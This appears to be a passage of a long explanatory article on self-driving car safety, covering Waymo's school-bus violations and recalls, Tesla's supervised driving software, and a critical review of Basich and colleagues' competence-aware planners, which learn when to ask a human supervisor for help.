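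Waymo's engineers noticed that the rate of such events was rising, found the cause in October and wrote a correction. The company installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. The recall that followed on 10 December covered 3,067 cars but required no further work because they already had the update.

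The violations continued. The Austin school district, which records them with cameras on its buses, had counted 19 by late November. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of these came after Waymo had told the district that the problem was fixed. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the count at 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these nine happened before the August release, that release cannot fully explain the problem.

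An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The software had detected that it needed help, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were still boarding. Waymo had written in 2020 that its cars needed no remote assistance for anything critical to safety, yet in this case the car relied on a remote worker for a safety-critical decision.

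In 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but not every violation leads to a citation, and the first case that Waymo traced to the fault did not. A period without citations is also weaker evidence if the cars met fewer stopped buses, as happens during school holidays.

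### Why the crash record did not reveal the fault

Waymo linked 12 citations to the August release, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. None of the incidents involved a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics Waymo publishes.

Even if there had been collisions, the average crash rate could have hidden the problem. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. Suppose there are 5,000 such encounters, each lasting a tenth of a mile. They would make up 500 of the two million miles, or 0.025%. If the cars went from being as safe around buses as elsewhere to being ten times as dangerous there, their overall crash rate would rise by less than a quarter of one per cent. A fleet can therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still handle a particular situation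 badly.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the violations were harmless. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that Austin's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations by mid-January. If each carried the same independent chance of a collision, 22 without a collision would show only that this chance was below about 13%. Children were visible in seven of the recordings, and for those seven alone the limit is about 35%. The true risk may well have been much lower, since Waymo says the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed, but that argument relies on knowledge of the sensors rather than on the 22 cases.

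Waymo's main reply is that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company is confident its cars are also safer around school buses. Human drivers do commit the same violation, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. Testing Waymo's claim would require the number of violations per encounter for both groups. Even that comparison would miss how widely a single fault can spread. One driver's bad habit affects one car, while a fault in Waymo's release reached most of its fleet within weeks. The correction spread just as fast, reaching every affected car in 12 days.

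A similar issue arose on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both drivers start at the same speed in the model, the comparison is evidence that the car braked quickly, but not that 17 mph was a safe speed on a street with children and double-parked cars. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

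### Taking back permission

A developer that finds a gap can correct the software, withdraw the car from the situations where the gap occurs, or both. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether the company had done so. Waymo's cars were still on the road at those hours in January. The incident on the 12th happened at 7:55 a.m., and the district repeated its request later that month.

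Waymo responded differently when, from early April 2026, its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones more than a dozen times. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a correction, then recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). It had recalled about 3,800 a month earlier, after an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Unlike a software correction, a restriction protects people even if engineers have misunderstood the cause. A restriction would have prevented the violation of 12 January, which the November update did not.

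A taxi idled by restrictions earns nothing, and its passengers must travel some other way, perhaps with a less safe driver. A car that has already entered a situation it cannot handle may also have no safe way out. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles. Cruise's car caused harm while trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, which Koopman notes means only a stable stop.

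### Tesla: a record that includes the driver

Waymo and Cruise ran services with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells software that steers, brakes and navigates while the driver watches and remains responsible. The software's safety record in ordinary use therefore reflects both the software and the driver. A fault that the driver corrects in time produces no crash, so a low crash rate does not show how safely the software would drive alone.

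In 2024 AMCI, a company that tests vehicles, drove a Tesla for about 1,000 miles with this software and had to intervene over 75 times, about once every 13 miles. It warned that good early impressions make drivers complacent. If interventions came at random, averaging one every 13 miles, 69% of five-mile trips would need none, and about a third of new owners would complete their first three such trips without one. They might reasonably feel that the software didn't need supervision, although they would have to intervene about four times in the next 50 miles.

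Better software can make this worse. If the software needed help a tenth as often, nearly nine in ten owners would get through those three trips without a problem, and a typical driver would go more than 130 miles between interventions. Each lapse of attention would be less likely to coincide with a fault, but lapses would probably become more common, and more drivers would be unprepared for the few remaining faults. Whether the roads became safer would depend on which effect was larger.

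AMCI's figure measures interventions rather than crashes, so it should not be compared with Waymo's crash rate. Some of the 75 interventions may have prevented a crash, while others may only have corrected a poor choice of lane. Waymo simulates what would have happened without each takeover to tell these cases apart. Counts of incidents reported to regulators give no rate without the number of miles driven. This limitation applies to the 58 incident reports that, according to BGR, led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's software.

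Tesla also opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. These trips correspond to the stage at which Waymo keeps a trained operator on board. The company can learn from them where the software needs help if it records every intervention and works out what would have happened without it. If it counts only crashes, a long run of trips without one may be due as much to the employee as to the software.

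## A driving planner that starts with limited autonomy and learns from its supervisor

The planner developed by Basich and colleagues learns from its supervisor's interventions as it drives, whereas a company that tests cars with an employee on board has to collect the interventions and interpret them afterwards. The planner starts with limits on what it may do alone, learns to predict how its supervisor will react to each manoeuvre, and requests its supervisor's permission to do more alone where it predicts few objections. Basich and colleagues call this a competence-aware system. They published the method in 2020 and a fuller version, with new simulations, in 2022.

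Their main example is the car stuck behind a parked truck that hides the oncoming lane. The car can stop and wait, edge out for a better view, or go. For each action, the planner also chooses one of the four levels of autonomy, which determines how the supervisor can respond. The table shows the levels and the costs that Basich and colleagues gave them in a simulation of driving around a town. In that simulation, waiting at an intersection costs 1 and making a turn costs 10.

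| Level of autonomy | What the supervisor does | How she can respond | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drives the car herself | – | 10 |
| Verified | Decides on each action in advance | Approval or refusal | 2, plus 3 for a refusal |
| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or no response | 1, plus 10 for an override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | – | 0 |

### The three models

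The planner combines three models. The domain model describes the road: the situations the car can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each outcome and the cost of each action. The planner looks for the policy, a choice of action for every situation, that reaches the destination at the lowest expected cost. If V(s) is the expected cost of the rest of the journey from situation s, then

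V(s) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where C(s, a) is the cost of the chosen action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over every situation that could come next.

The autonomy model contains the levels, the cost of working at each one, and the autonomy profile κ, which limits the levels the car can use in a given situation. For example, κ might limit the car to two levels, no autonomy and verified autonomy, for passing the truck without a view of the oncoming lane. Some limits are permanent. The law may forbid the car to drive itself in a school zone, and its makers may forbid it to hand control to a drowsy driver. Other limits are tentative and can be relaxed as the car learns. For instance, the car may at first need approval to edge out when its view is blocked, and later do this unsupervised.

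The feedback model predicts the supervisor's behaviour. Its main part, the feedback profile λ, gives the probability of each response to an action at a given level of autonomy. These probabilities can also depend on the car's previous level, since a supervisor who has been watching for a while may be less likely to intervene than one who has just looked up. The model also covers the burden that helping places on the supervisor and what she would do if she took control. The planner has to learn λ. In the simulations, it started by treating every response as equally likely and then used each actual response as a labelled example.

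With these models, the planner can predict how an action would turn out at each level. Under supervision, the car completes its action unless the supervisor takes over. With verified autonomy, the car goes ahead if she approves and stays where it is if she refuses. If verified autonomy were the only level and the supervisor refused every action, the car would wait behind the truck forever. Basich and colleagues therefore advise including a level such as no autonomy, at which a person can always finish the job.

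### Competence as the cheapest level

Basich and colleagues define the system's competence at an action, in a given situation, as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, assuming perfect knowledge of how the supervisor responds. In symbols,

χ(s, a) = the level l that minimizes q(s, a, l; λᴴ),

where λᴴ stands for the supervisor's true response probabilities and q is the expected cost of taking action a at level l and planning optimally from then on.

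With the costs in the table, supervised autonomy adds 1 + 10p on average if the supervisor overrides a manoeuvre with probability p, while giving her the wheel from the start adds 10. Supervised autonomy therefore has the lower expected cost when p is below 90%. If she would override the manoeuvre 95% of the time, letting the car try adds 10.5, so the car should hand over at once, even if she is willing to let it try. This is why Basich and colleagues use the level with the lowest expected cost in their definition instead of the highest level the supervisor allows, although they expect the two to be the same in most cases.

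Unsupervised autonomy doesn't fit this comparison so well. It requires nothing from the supervisor, and in the simulation she never overrides it. On that basis alone, it would rank best even for a manoeuvre that she would always have stopped under supervision, unless the domain model predicted a bad outcome. Yet Basich and colleagues treat no autonomy as the right level for such a manoeuvre. In practice, then, competence must mean the lowest-cost level the supervisor would permit, and keeping the car's autonomy limited depends heavily on her refusing permission when she should.

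Competence in this sense depends on both the car and its supervisor. A car that passes trucks safely 99.9% of the time has low competence if its supervisor always grabs the wheel. Basich and colleagues accept that the system is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be.

The researchers made the supervisor's judgement the standard for three reasons. A definition based on success rate would need a threshold, which they consider arbitrary. A supervisor can also account for dangers the car cannot detect, such as black ice, and the car can stay within the limits she sets even when it has no model of the reasons for them. Finally, they wanted a system that completes every task with the right amount of help, much as a good employee knows when to ask a colleague, and a list of the tasks it can do alone would not be enough for that.

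The argument about thresholds is the weakest of these. For the delivery robot in the first section, a threshold of 10% followed from the costs of a failure and of a call for help. Developers can derive a threshold this way if they can estimate such costs, and if they can't, they will also struggle to use this planner, because it needs the same costs to compare levels. The argument about black ice is much stronger, because no amount of data from the car's sensors would reveal a danger they cannot detect.

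### Choosing the starting profile

Developers could simplify the planner's problem by allowing just one level of autonomy for each action in each situation, so that it only has to choose actions. But the car might then never reach its best level, because it can only move between adjacent levels. Suppose a car starts with no autonomy for passing trucks. Its supervisor would let it pass while she watches, but she refuses to approve each movement in advance because the constant questions distract her. The car cannot reach supervised autonomy without going through verified autonomy, so it never gets past no autonomy. Basich and colleagues left verified autonomy out of their 2022 simulation of passing a truck out of a similar concern, that asking for approval before every action might be impractical or even dangerous.

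Allowing every level of autonomy from the start avoids this problem because the best policy is available immediately. But the planner has many more policies to search, and the car may act unsupervised in places where it should not, before it has learned anything about them.

Basich and colleagues advise setting the limits according to how serious a failure would be, which leads to a profile between these extremes. For a car, they would start with tight limits near pedestrians, in poor visibility and at large intersections, and looser ones on highways if early tests suggest that the risk there is low. Their simulated car was allowed to use all four levels of autonomy on clear stretches of road, but it was not allowed to drive unsupervised at intersections or behind an obstruction.

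The profile also has to allow for how quickly help can arrive. In the 2020 simulation of passing a truck, the car needed approval to enter the oncoming lane. Once there, it could not safely stop and wait for an answer, so verified autonomy was no longer an option. It had to continue under supervision or let the supervisor drive.

### Gated exploration

A planner that used only the levels it already had would never find out how the supervisor responds at the others. Learning systems usually solve this problem by trying things at random, which would be dangerous in traffic. Basich and colleagues instead use what they call gated exploration, in which a person has to approve any new level first. For a given action in a given situation, it works as follows:

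1. The planner picks a level at random from those it may already use and those adjacent to them. It is more likely to pick a level that it expects to be cheap.
2. If the profile already contains that level, nothing changes.
3. If not, the planner asks the supervisor for permission to use it.
4. If she agrees, the planner adds the level to the profile for that action in that situation. If she refuses, the profile stays the same.

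Suppose the car may pass trucks at every level of autonomy except unsupervised. Over time, it learns that the supervisor rarely overrides it in daylight with a clear view and little traffic. It predicts that passing unsupervised would be more efficient in those conditions and asks her for permission. If she agrees, it may pass trucks unsupervised on a quiet, clear afternoon, but not at night.

In the simulations, the planner picked levels of autonomy using a standard formula that weights each level by e raised to the power of minus its expected cost. If the only candidates are supervised autonomy, with an expected cost of 3, and unsupervised autonomy, with an expected cost of 2, the planner picks unsupervised autonomy 73% of the time. Basich and colleagues added a correction that raises a level's weight each time the planner passes it over, so that no level goes untried for long.

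Because the planner can add only adjacent levels, a car cannot go from no autonomy to unsupervised autonomy in a single request. However, the rule sets no minimum number of manoeuvres between requests, so the supervisor decides whether she has seen enough.

### What the guarantees promise

Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if its profile contains only levels that the supervisor would allow. They prove that a system that starts level-safe and uses gated exploration stays level-safe. This holds because the profile changes only when the supervisor agrees to add a level.

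This is nearly true by definition. A level counts as allowed if there is any chance that the supervisor would permit it, so even a mistaken yes counts. Suppose she wrongly agrees to one request in 100, and the planner asks again each time it picks the same level. After 100 requests, there is a 63% chance that she has agreed at least once. A single yes adds the level permanently, and the system would still count as level-safe.

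The proof also assumes that the set of levels the supervisor allows never changes. If she loses confidence in the car after a near miss, the profile will still contain levels she allowed earlier but would now refuse.

Basich and colleagues also prove that the system eventually becomes level-optimal, meaning that it performs every action at the level that matches its competence. The proof relies on the law of large numbers. As responses accumulate, the planner's estimates approach the supervisor's true response probabilities, and from those it can calculate the cheapest level. This requires all of the following:

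- The starting profile is level-safe.
- The supervisor's responses are reasonably consistent, and their probabilities stay fixed over time.
- The system keeps returning to every combination of situation and action.
- A path of adjacent levels, each acceptable to the supervisor, leads from the starting profile to the best level.
- The planner follows gated exploration until it expects further feedback to make almost no difference to its choice of level, and then keeps to the best level it has found.

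Basich and colleagues acknowledge that real supervisors will change their responses as they get to know a system. They argue that early mistakes will stop mattering once the supervisor's views settle, and they suggest a training period and standard criteria for when to intervene. But those views can settle only if the system's abilities stay the same, and developers keep updating its software. A profile learned before a release like Waymo's in August 2025 would still contain every permission the supervisor gave the old software.

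The theorem also requires the car to keep returning to every situation, which is even harder to achieve on real roads. It guarantees convergence only in the long run, with no limit on how many visits that takes or how many errors the car makes along the way. A car that meets a particular kind of hazard twice a year will learn very slowly how its supervisor reacts to it. The theorem therefore helps least in rare situations, which developers are also least likely to have tested.

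### How quickly the simulated systems learned

In the 2022 navigation simulation, the car drove between points on a simplified map of Amherst, Massachusetts. A program acted as the supervisor and had fixed rules for when to override the car. For example, it was to override any attempt to overtake on a single-lane road, but to override a right turn only when a pedestrian, another vehicle and something blocking the view were all present. Basich and colleagues varied the program's consistency, meaning how often it followed the rules. The rest of the time it picked a response at random.

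On one fixed route, with a supervisor whose consistency was 0.9, the planner lowered both its expected and its actual average cost within 40 feedback signals. It did much better than a car that always drove under supervision and ignored how often its supervisor stepped in. That car needed help at the same rate for all 100 trips, while the planner's need for help levelled off. The comparison shows the benefit of learning over constant supervision, but it doesn't show how much better the planner would do than a car with a fixed profile that an engineer had chosen well.

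As the planner learned where it needed help, it also began to choose routes that avoided the centre of Amherst and the university campus, with their pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. Including the supervisor in the plan lets a car save her effort by staying away from places where it would need her.

Over random trips, the system became level-optimal in every situation it could reach, whichever supervisor it had. It needed about twice as many signals from the supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 as from those with 0.9 or 1.0. The costs may partly explain this difference. Under supervision there are only two possible responses, so a supervisor who responds at random 20% of the time overrides a bad manoeuvre on 90% of occasions. Supervised autonomy then adds a cost of 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, the same as letting the supervisor drive, so the planner has little basis for choosing between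 them. The planner learned almost as fast from a supervisor who started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 per trip as from the more consistent ones. This result is less impressive because that supervisor was perfectly consistent from the fifth trip onwards.

Learning to pass the truck took longer. The system needed slightly more than 100 signals to become level-optimal in all the situations it could reach, partly because Basich and colleagues set a stricter condition for granting unsupervised autonomy. It never became level-optimal in every possible situation because it never encountered some of them. Its cost came close to the minimum before it had finished learning, which suggests that it learned the common situations first.

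The 2020 simulations show how a system moves up through the levels. A robot delivered packages across a campus with crosswalks and coloured doors. It could see the colours but did not know what they meant, and the meaning changed from building to building, so it had to learn from its supervisor which doors it could open. At crosswalks and doors it started with only no autonomy and verified autonomy. On a single repeated delivery, Basich and colleagues recorded this share of actions at each level:

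| Delivery | None | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| 25th | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 100th | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| 150th | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot used verified and supervised autonomy only while it was learning, and by the end it either worked alone or let a person do the job. It needed about 275 signals to get close to full level-optimality on the situations this delivery involved. With random deliveries, it needed about 375 to get close across the whole campus. Its expected cost rose at first, while it was experimenting, and then fell steadily.

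Basich and colleagues argue that these signals don't burden the supervisor, because they come from help the robot would have needed anyway. The argument works well for approvals and overrides, but requests to change the profile are extra work, and nobody had to answer them in these simulations.

### How much evidence a permission rests on

In the 2022 paper's simulations, a program gave permission in place of the supervisor. When the planner picked unsupervised autonomy, the program allowed it if the likelihood of an override was below 0.15 in the navigation simulation, or below 0.05 for passing the truck. The simulations clearly show that the planner can learn a supervisor's rules, but they do not test whether people would grant permission at the right time.

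A simple calculation illustrates how little evidence might be enough to meet such limits. Suppose the planner starts with a uniform prior for the override rate of one manoeuvre. After n attempts without an override, its estimate of that rate is 1/(n + 2). Basich and colleagues instead estimated the likelihoods with random forests, a machine-learning method that also generalizes between similar situations.

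| Limit on the estimated override rate | Attempts needed without an override | Estimate at that point | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 | 14.3% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 4.8% | 15% |

Five attempts without an override would therefore be enough for unsupervised autonomy under the looser limit, although the data would still be compatible with an override rate of 45%. A manoeuvre that the supervisor overrides 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of going five attempts without an override. If the car met 100 different situations with that override rate and learned about each one separately, about 17 of them would pass on their first five attempts, which is another form of the winner's curse.

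If the program required the upper bound itself to be below the limit, the car would need 19 attempts without an override instead of 5 under the looser limit, and 59 instead of 19 under the stricter one. At a cost of 1 per supervised attempt, the 40 additional attempts under the stricter limit would cost as much as four overrides. They are worthwhile if a mistake could cause a head-on crash, but would probably be wasteful for a manoeuvre where the worst outcome is a short delay.

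Whether a 5% limit is strict depends on why the supervisor overrides the car. If every override prevents a crash, a car that needs one in every 20 passes is far too dangerous to drive alone. If the supervisor is mostly impatient with a cautious car, the same rate may be harmless. Waymo uses simulations to tell these cases apart, but this planner counts all overrides the same way.

### A supervisor who trusts too much

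The bigger problem is that "safe" in these proofs means "allowed by the supervisor". Suppose the car makes a mistake that needs correcting on one pass in ten, but oncoming drivers brake each time and nobody crashes. An attentive supervisor overrides 10% of passes, which is above the 5% limit, so her car stays supervised. A less attentive supervisor notices only four mistakes in ten and overrides 4% of passes. The planner cannot distinguish a mistake she missed from a good pass, so after enough passes her car is allowed to pass unsupervised. Its uncorrected mistakes then rise from six in every 100 passes to ten. By Basich and colleagues' definitions, this car is still level-safe, and more competent than the identical car with the attentive supervisor.

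Basich and colleagues mainly discuss the opposite effect of this dependence, in which a supervisor who understands the system poorly holds it back. For part of their 2022 method, they assume that the supervisor understands the system well enough to stop any action it cannot perform. They suggest training and standard criteria to achieve this, and leave the detection of failures to other research. This limits the paper's scope reasonably, but it excludes one of the main dangers. A driver who has seen a long run of good passes may grow complacent, as AMCI warned about Tesla's software, and then override the system less often and approve its actions more readily.

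The domain model gives some protection. In the simulation of passing the truck, a crash carries a very large penalty, and the model specifies that driving into an oncoming vehicle causes one, so the planner would avoid doing so even if the supervisor allowed it. This works only for dangers that the developers have described correctly, and Basich and colleagues assume that the model is accurate enough wherever the supervisor lets the car act alone. Neither safeguard covers a danger that both the developers and the supervisor have overlooked. Cruise had apparently overlooked one such danger when it let its cars pull over unaided after a collision.

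The planner also relies on the supervisor to do well when she takes over. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues criticize the 2020 version for assuming that the human driver is always perfect, so that handing over always keeps the car safe. In their example of a drone that takes photographs, an alert operator gets a good picture 90% of the time, the drone alone 60% and a tired operator 30%, so handing control to a tired operator lowers the chance of a good picture.

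Two of the planner's designers later accepted much of this criticism. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) says the original model essentially treats the human as "a stationary black box oracle", and extends that model to supervisors whose performance varies. People also make mistakes when they only have to answer a question. In Austin, a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

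A fixed success rate would not necessarily be a better standard. A supervisor who knows the local roads may see dangers that no test has covered, and an attentive one will catch mistakes that the car cannot detect. The method is likely to work best when the supervisor understands the car well, can see the results of its actions and has no reason to hurry. Her judgement is then valuable evidence of the car's true competence, though not a direct measurement.

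### Taking autonomy away again

Gated exploration only adds levels to the profile, but the planner can still choose a lower one. It will do so if overrides become frequent enough to make the higher level a worse choice. For example, if a supervisor starts to override the car more often on wet roads, the car could return to letting her drive there.

This correction depends on overrides, and a car that works unsupervised may not receive any. In the 2020 simulation of passing a truck, the system ended up using only unsupervised actions, and from then on it learned nothing from its supervisor. If a fault had appeared later, no override would have raised the expected cost of working alone, so nothing would have prompted the planner to return to a lower level of autonomy.

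The same gap affects developers who overestimate their system. If they rely on early tests and allow unsupervised autonomy where the supervisor would have refused it, the starting profile is not level-safe and the guarantee of level-safety doesn't apply. Gated exploration has no step that would remove that level of autonomy. The method is therefore much better at correcting a starting profile that allows too little autonomy than one that allows too much.

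Developers can add the missing step. They could reset part of the profile after a software update or a near miss, as Waymo in effect did when it restricted its cars' freeway driving. They could also have the car return to supervision for a random sample of manoeuvres, so that it keeps receiving the supervisor's responses. These checks take some of her time and gain little if the car already performs a manoeuvre well, but if it has been making mistakes unobserved, they give her a chance to notice them, provided that she is paying attention.

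## When the planner lacks the information its supervisor uses

In an example adapted from Basich and colleagues, a delivery robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and its planner represents only whether a door is open or closed. The robot's supervisor approves every attempt on a push door and refuses every attempt on a pull door. Her responses are correct and consistent, but they look random in the planner's model, which treats all closed doors alike. The planner therefore learns a single level of autonomy for all closed doors, which must be wrong for one kind or the other.

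Suppose half of the closed doors are pull doors, and the robot may either ask for approval or have a person open the door. As in the driving simulation, each request has a cost of 2, a refusal adds 3, and handing over has a cost of 10. The planner expects a 50% chance of approval each time it asks, so it expects a total cost of 7 to get approval and prefers asking. But at a pull door, the supervisor will refuse the second request for the same reason as the first. The robot keeps asking, and refusals accumulate in its record. Once its estimate of the approval rate falls below about 38%, it hands every closed door to a person, including the ones it could open itself.

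The convergence proof still holds in this case, but it guarantees only the best level for the features the planner uses. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that this level may be low.

A missing feature can also lead to too much autonomy. Suppose only four closed doors in 100 are pull doors, and the supervisor stops the robot at each of them. The override rate is then 4%, just under the 5% limit for unsupervised autonomy in the simulation of passing a truck. With that limit, the robot could work unsupervised at every closed door, including the pull doors, where its supervisor would always have stopped it.

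### Overrides by two safety drivers

Basich and colleagues looked for missing features in data from a prototype self-driving car. Two safety drivers supervised the car and could override it by braking or accelerating. For each driver, the researchers correlated three types of override with each of the 11 features in the car's planning model.

The features linked to overrides differed between the drivers. One feature correlated at −0.549 with one type of override by the second driver, but at only −0.168 with that type by the first. Another had a correlation of 0.255 for the second driver and −0.146 for the first. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single model of responses will fit every supervisor.

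Most of the correlations were weak, with 54 of the 66 smaller than 0.3 in size. The paper's text states that none exceeded 0.4 in size, but its table includes −0.549 and −0.410, both for the second driver. Basich and colleagues, who call the analysis preliminary, take the weak correlations as a sign that the drivers were responding to things the model left out.

That is plausible, but weak correlations can also occur when no feature is missing. In the researchers' navigation simulation, the supervisor overrides a right turn only when three features are all present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, its correlation with the override is only about 0.38, even though the three together predict the override perfectly.

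Drivers also take over for reasons that have little to do with the car's competence. In another of Basich and colleagues' examples, a car correctly waits behind a parked truck while an oncoming vehicle passes, but its driver takes the wheel because other cars are queuing behind it. The queue doesn't affect whether the car can pass safely, so the car's designers had no reason to include it in the model. But without that information, the planner cannot predict the override. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) also mention that unnecessary interventions by safety drivers complicate the evaluation of self-driving systems.

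### Iterative state space refinement

Developers could give the planner every feature that the sensors record, but each added feature multiplies the number of situations the planner has to consider. Suppose they added whether there is a vehicle behind the car, to its left or to its right, whether the car has been waiting, whether it is dark, and whether the weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. The planner would then have 96 times as many situations to consider.

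Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, proposed adding only the features that help to predict the supervisor's responses. They later named the method iterative state space refinement. It works as follows:

1. The planner looks for a situation and action for which it has plenty of data but cannot predict any response with confidence.
2. It splits its record of past responses into a training set and a smaller validation set.
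3. It searches the unused features for those that best separate the responses in that situation. It can also try sets of features, because some matter only in combination.
4. It trains a new feedback model with each of the best candidates.
5. It tests these models on the validation set and picks the one that predicts best.
6. If that model is clearly better than the current one, the planner adds the feature and plans again. Otherwise it changes nothing.

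For the robot at the doors, the search would find that the opening mechanism perfectly separates the supervisor's approvals from the refusals. Once the planner adds this feature, it splits what it had treated as one situation into two, one where the supervisor is certain to approve and one where the supervisor is certain to refuse.

The method relies on the supervisor being consistent, since otherwise her mistakes could look like a missing feature. If she gives her usual response 95% of the time, six requests will produce three approvals and three refusals only about 0.2% of the time, so an even split is good evidence that a feature is missing. If she is only 80% consistent, an even split happens about 8% of the time, and the planner needs more data to distinguish a missing feature from her mistakes.

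A useless feature can also pass the final check by luck. In the 2022 version, the planner uses the same validation data to pick the best candidate and to check it, so the candidate's score tends to be inflated by chance (the winner's curse). Basich and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the new model to raise the Matthews correlation coefficient by at least 0.2, where random predictions score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

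Refinement requires no extra work from the supervisor because it reuses responses she has already given. It also leaves the planner's model of the physical world unchanged. A robot that learns to let a person open pull doors still has no model of what would happen if it tried to do so itself.

### Tests with a delivery robot

In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues simulated a robot making 200 deliveries between randomly chosen rooms on a campus. At first, the planner considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also considered visibility and pedestrian traffic at crosswalks, the size of doors, and whether the robot could push them open. To make these missing features harder to find, the researchers included misleading ones. In one building, for example, the colour of every door matched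 its size.

The planner added features for all four. The robot could not measure pedestrian traffic, so the planner used the time of day as a substitute. The planner became level-optimal in nearly all situations, while one without refinement stayed at about 93%. That figure is high mainly because most situations involved no door or crosswalk, and the robot could already work alone in those. The difference was clearer in the supervisor's workload. The refined planner's need for her responses had begun to level off by the 200th delivery, while the other planner's kept growing at a constant rate.

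The 2020 paper also tested a robot that repeated a single route. Without refinement, the planner was level-optimal in fewer than 40% of the situations it visited. With refinement it did much better, but it never found the missing crosswalk feature, because the route included only one crosswalk and the visibility there never changed. The robot could manage without the feature on that route, but if its developers sent it across the whole campus, it would treat a crosswalk at a blind corner like any other until it had collected enough new responses.

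The researchers also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. It first took the shortest route to its goal and needed a person to open a pull door. After the planner added door type as a feature, the robot went through a push door instead, but then tried another pull door nearby because the planner was not yet confident that door type explained the refusals. After another refusal, it took a longer route that used only push doors. The method can therefore run on a real robot, but three trips on one small map are little evidence of how reliably it picks the right feature.

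### Cautious, conscientious and rushed supervisors

In their 2022 paper, Basich and colleagues returned to the simulated car and gave it simulated supervisors with different habits. The cautious supervisor took over in bad weather, especially at night. The conscientious one took over when the car was holding up a vehicle behind it. The rushed one took over when the car waited too long or failed to go when it had priority. The planner initially lacked the features behind these habits, and the researchers also included features that no supervisor used.

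In the simulation of passing a truck, the refined planner needed fewer than 50 signals from any of the three supervisors to become level-optimal in all or nearly all the situations it visited. Without refinement, it settled on full human control in much of the state space. Full control was right in some conditions, such as snow with the cautious supervisor, but the planner could not distinguish them from conditions in which she would have let the car drive. In the navigation simulation, which used only the cautious and conscientious supervisors, refinement again greatly reduced the number of signals the planner needed, and it added only features that the supervisors used.

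The weather in these simulations had no effect on the car, so the cautious supervisor's interventions in snow prevented no accidents. Refinement therefore gives a more accurate picture of what she will allow, but not necessarily of the car's true competence. Handing over control in snow may still be sensible for her comfort, or because she cannot judge the car's manoeuvres when she can hardly see the road. But if developers take the profile to show what the car can do, they will conclude that it drives badly in snow.

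The rushed supervisor is more worrying. She overrides the car when it waits, so the planner learns a high penalty for waiting under her supervision. It can then either hand control to someone in a hurry or wait less. The crash penalty in its domain model still discourages dangerous moves.

### When the operator changes

A supervisor's responses can also vary with her condition, or change when someone else takes over. A remote operator may be tired, busy helping another vehicle, or working over a poor connection. The contextual model of Mahmud and colleagues adds this information to the planner's description of each situation, along with wider conditions such as the weather and the number of vehicles that need help. The planner can then learn a different level of autonomy for each operator in each condition. It also predicts how operators' conditions will change, so it can try to reach a difficult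 place when the right operator is likely to be free.

In Mahmud and colleagues' example, a robot can go to one of two destinations, with rewards of 100 and 10. The route to the 100-reward destination crosses ice next to water, which the robot must not enter. An expert operator can steer it across the ice, but the robot alone or an apprentice would probably end up in the water. On each trip, an expert or an apprentice is available with equal probability. The original planner cannot distinguish them, so it learns that human operators succeed on ice about half the time, and it always heads for the 10-reward destination. The contextual planner goes there only when an apprentice is available. When an expert is available, it drives itself to the ice and then asks for help.

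Mahmud and colleagues tested the model in two simulations. In one, a drone photographed four sites with help from an operator who could be available, partly available or busy. They compared several planners, all with full knowledge of how the operator would respond:

| Planner | Reward for the mission | Cost of the operator's help | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 213 | 24 | 188 |
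| Costen and colleagues' model, with the cost of help added | 228 | 52 | 175 |
| Original | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Operator does everything | 263 | 241 | 22 |

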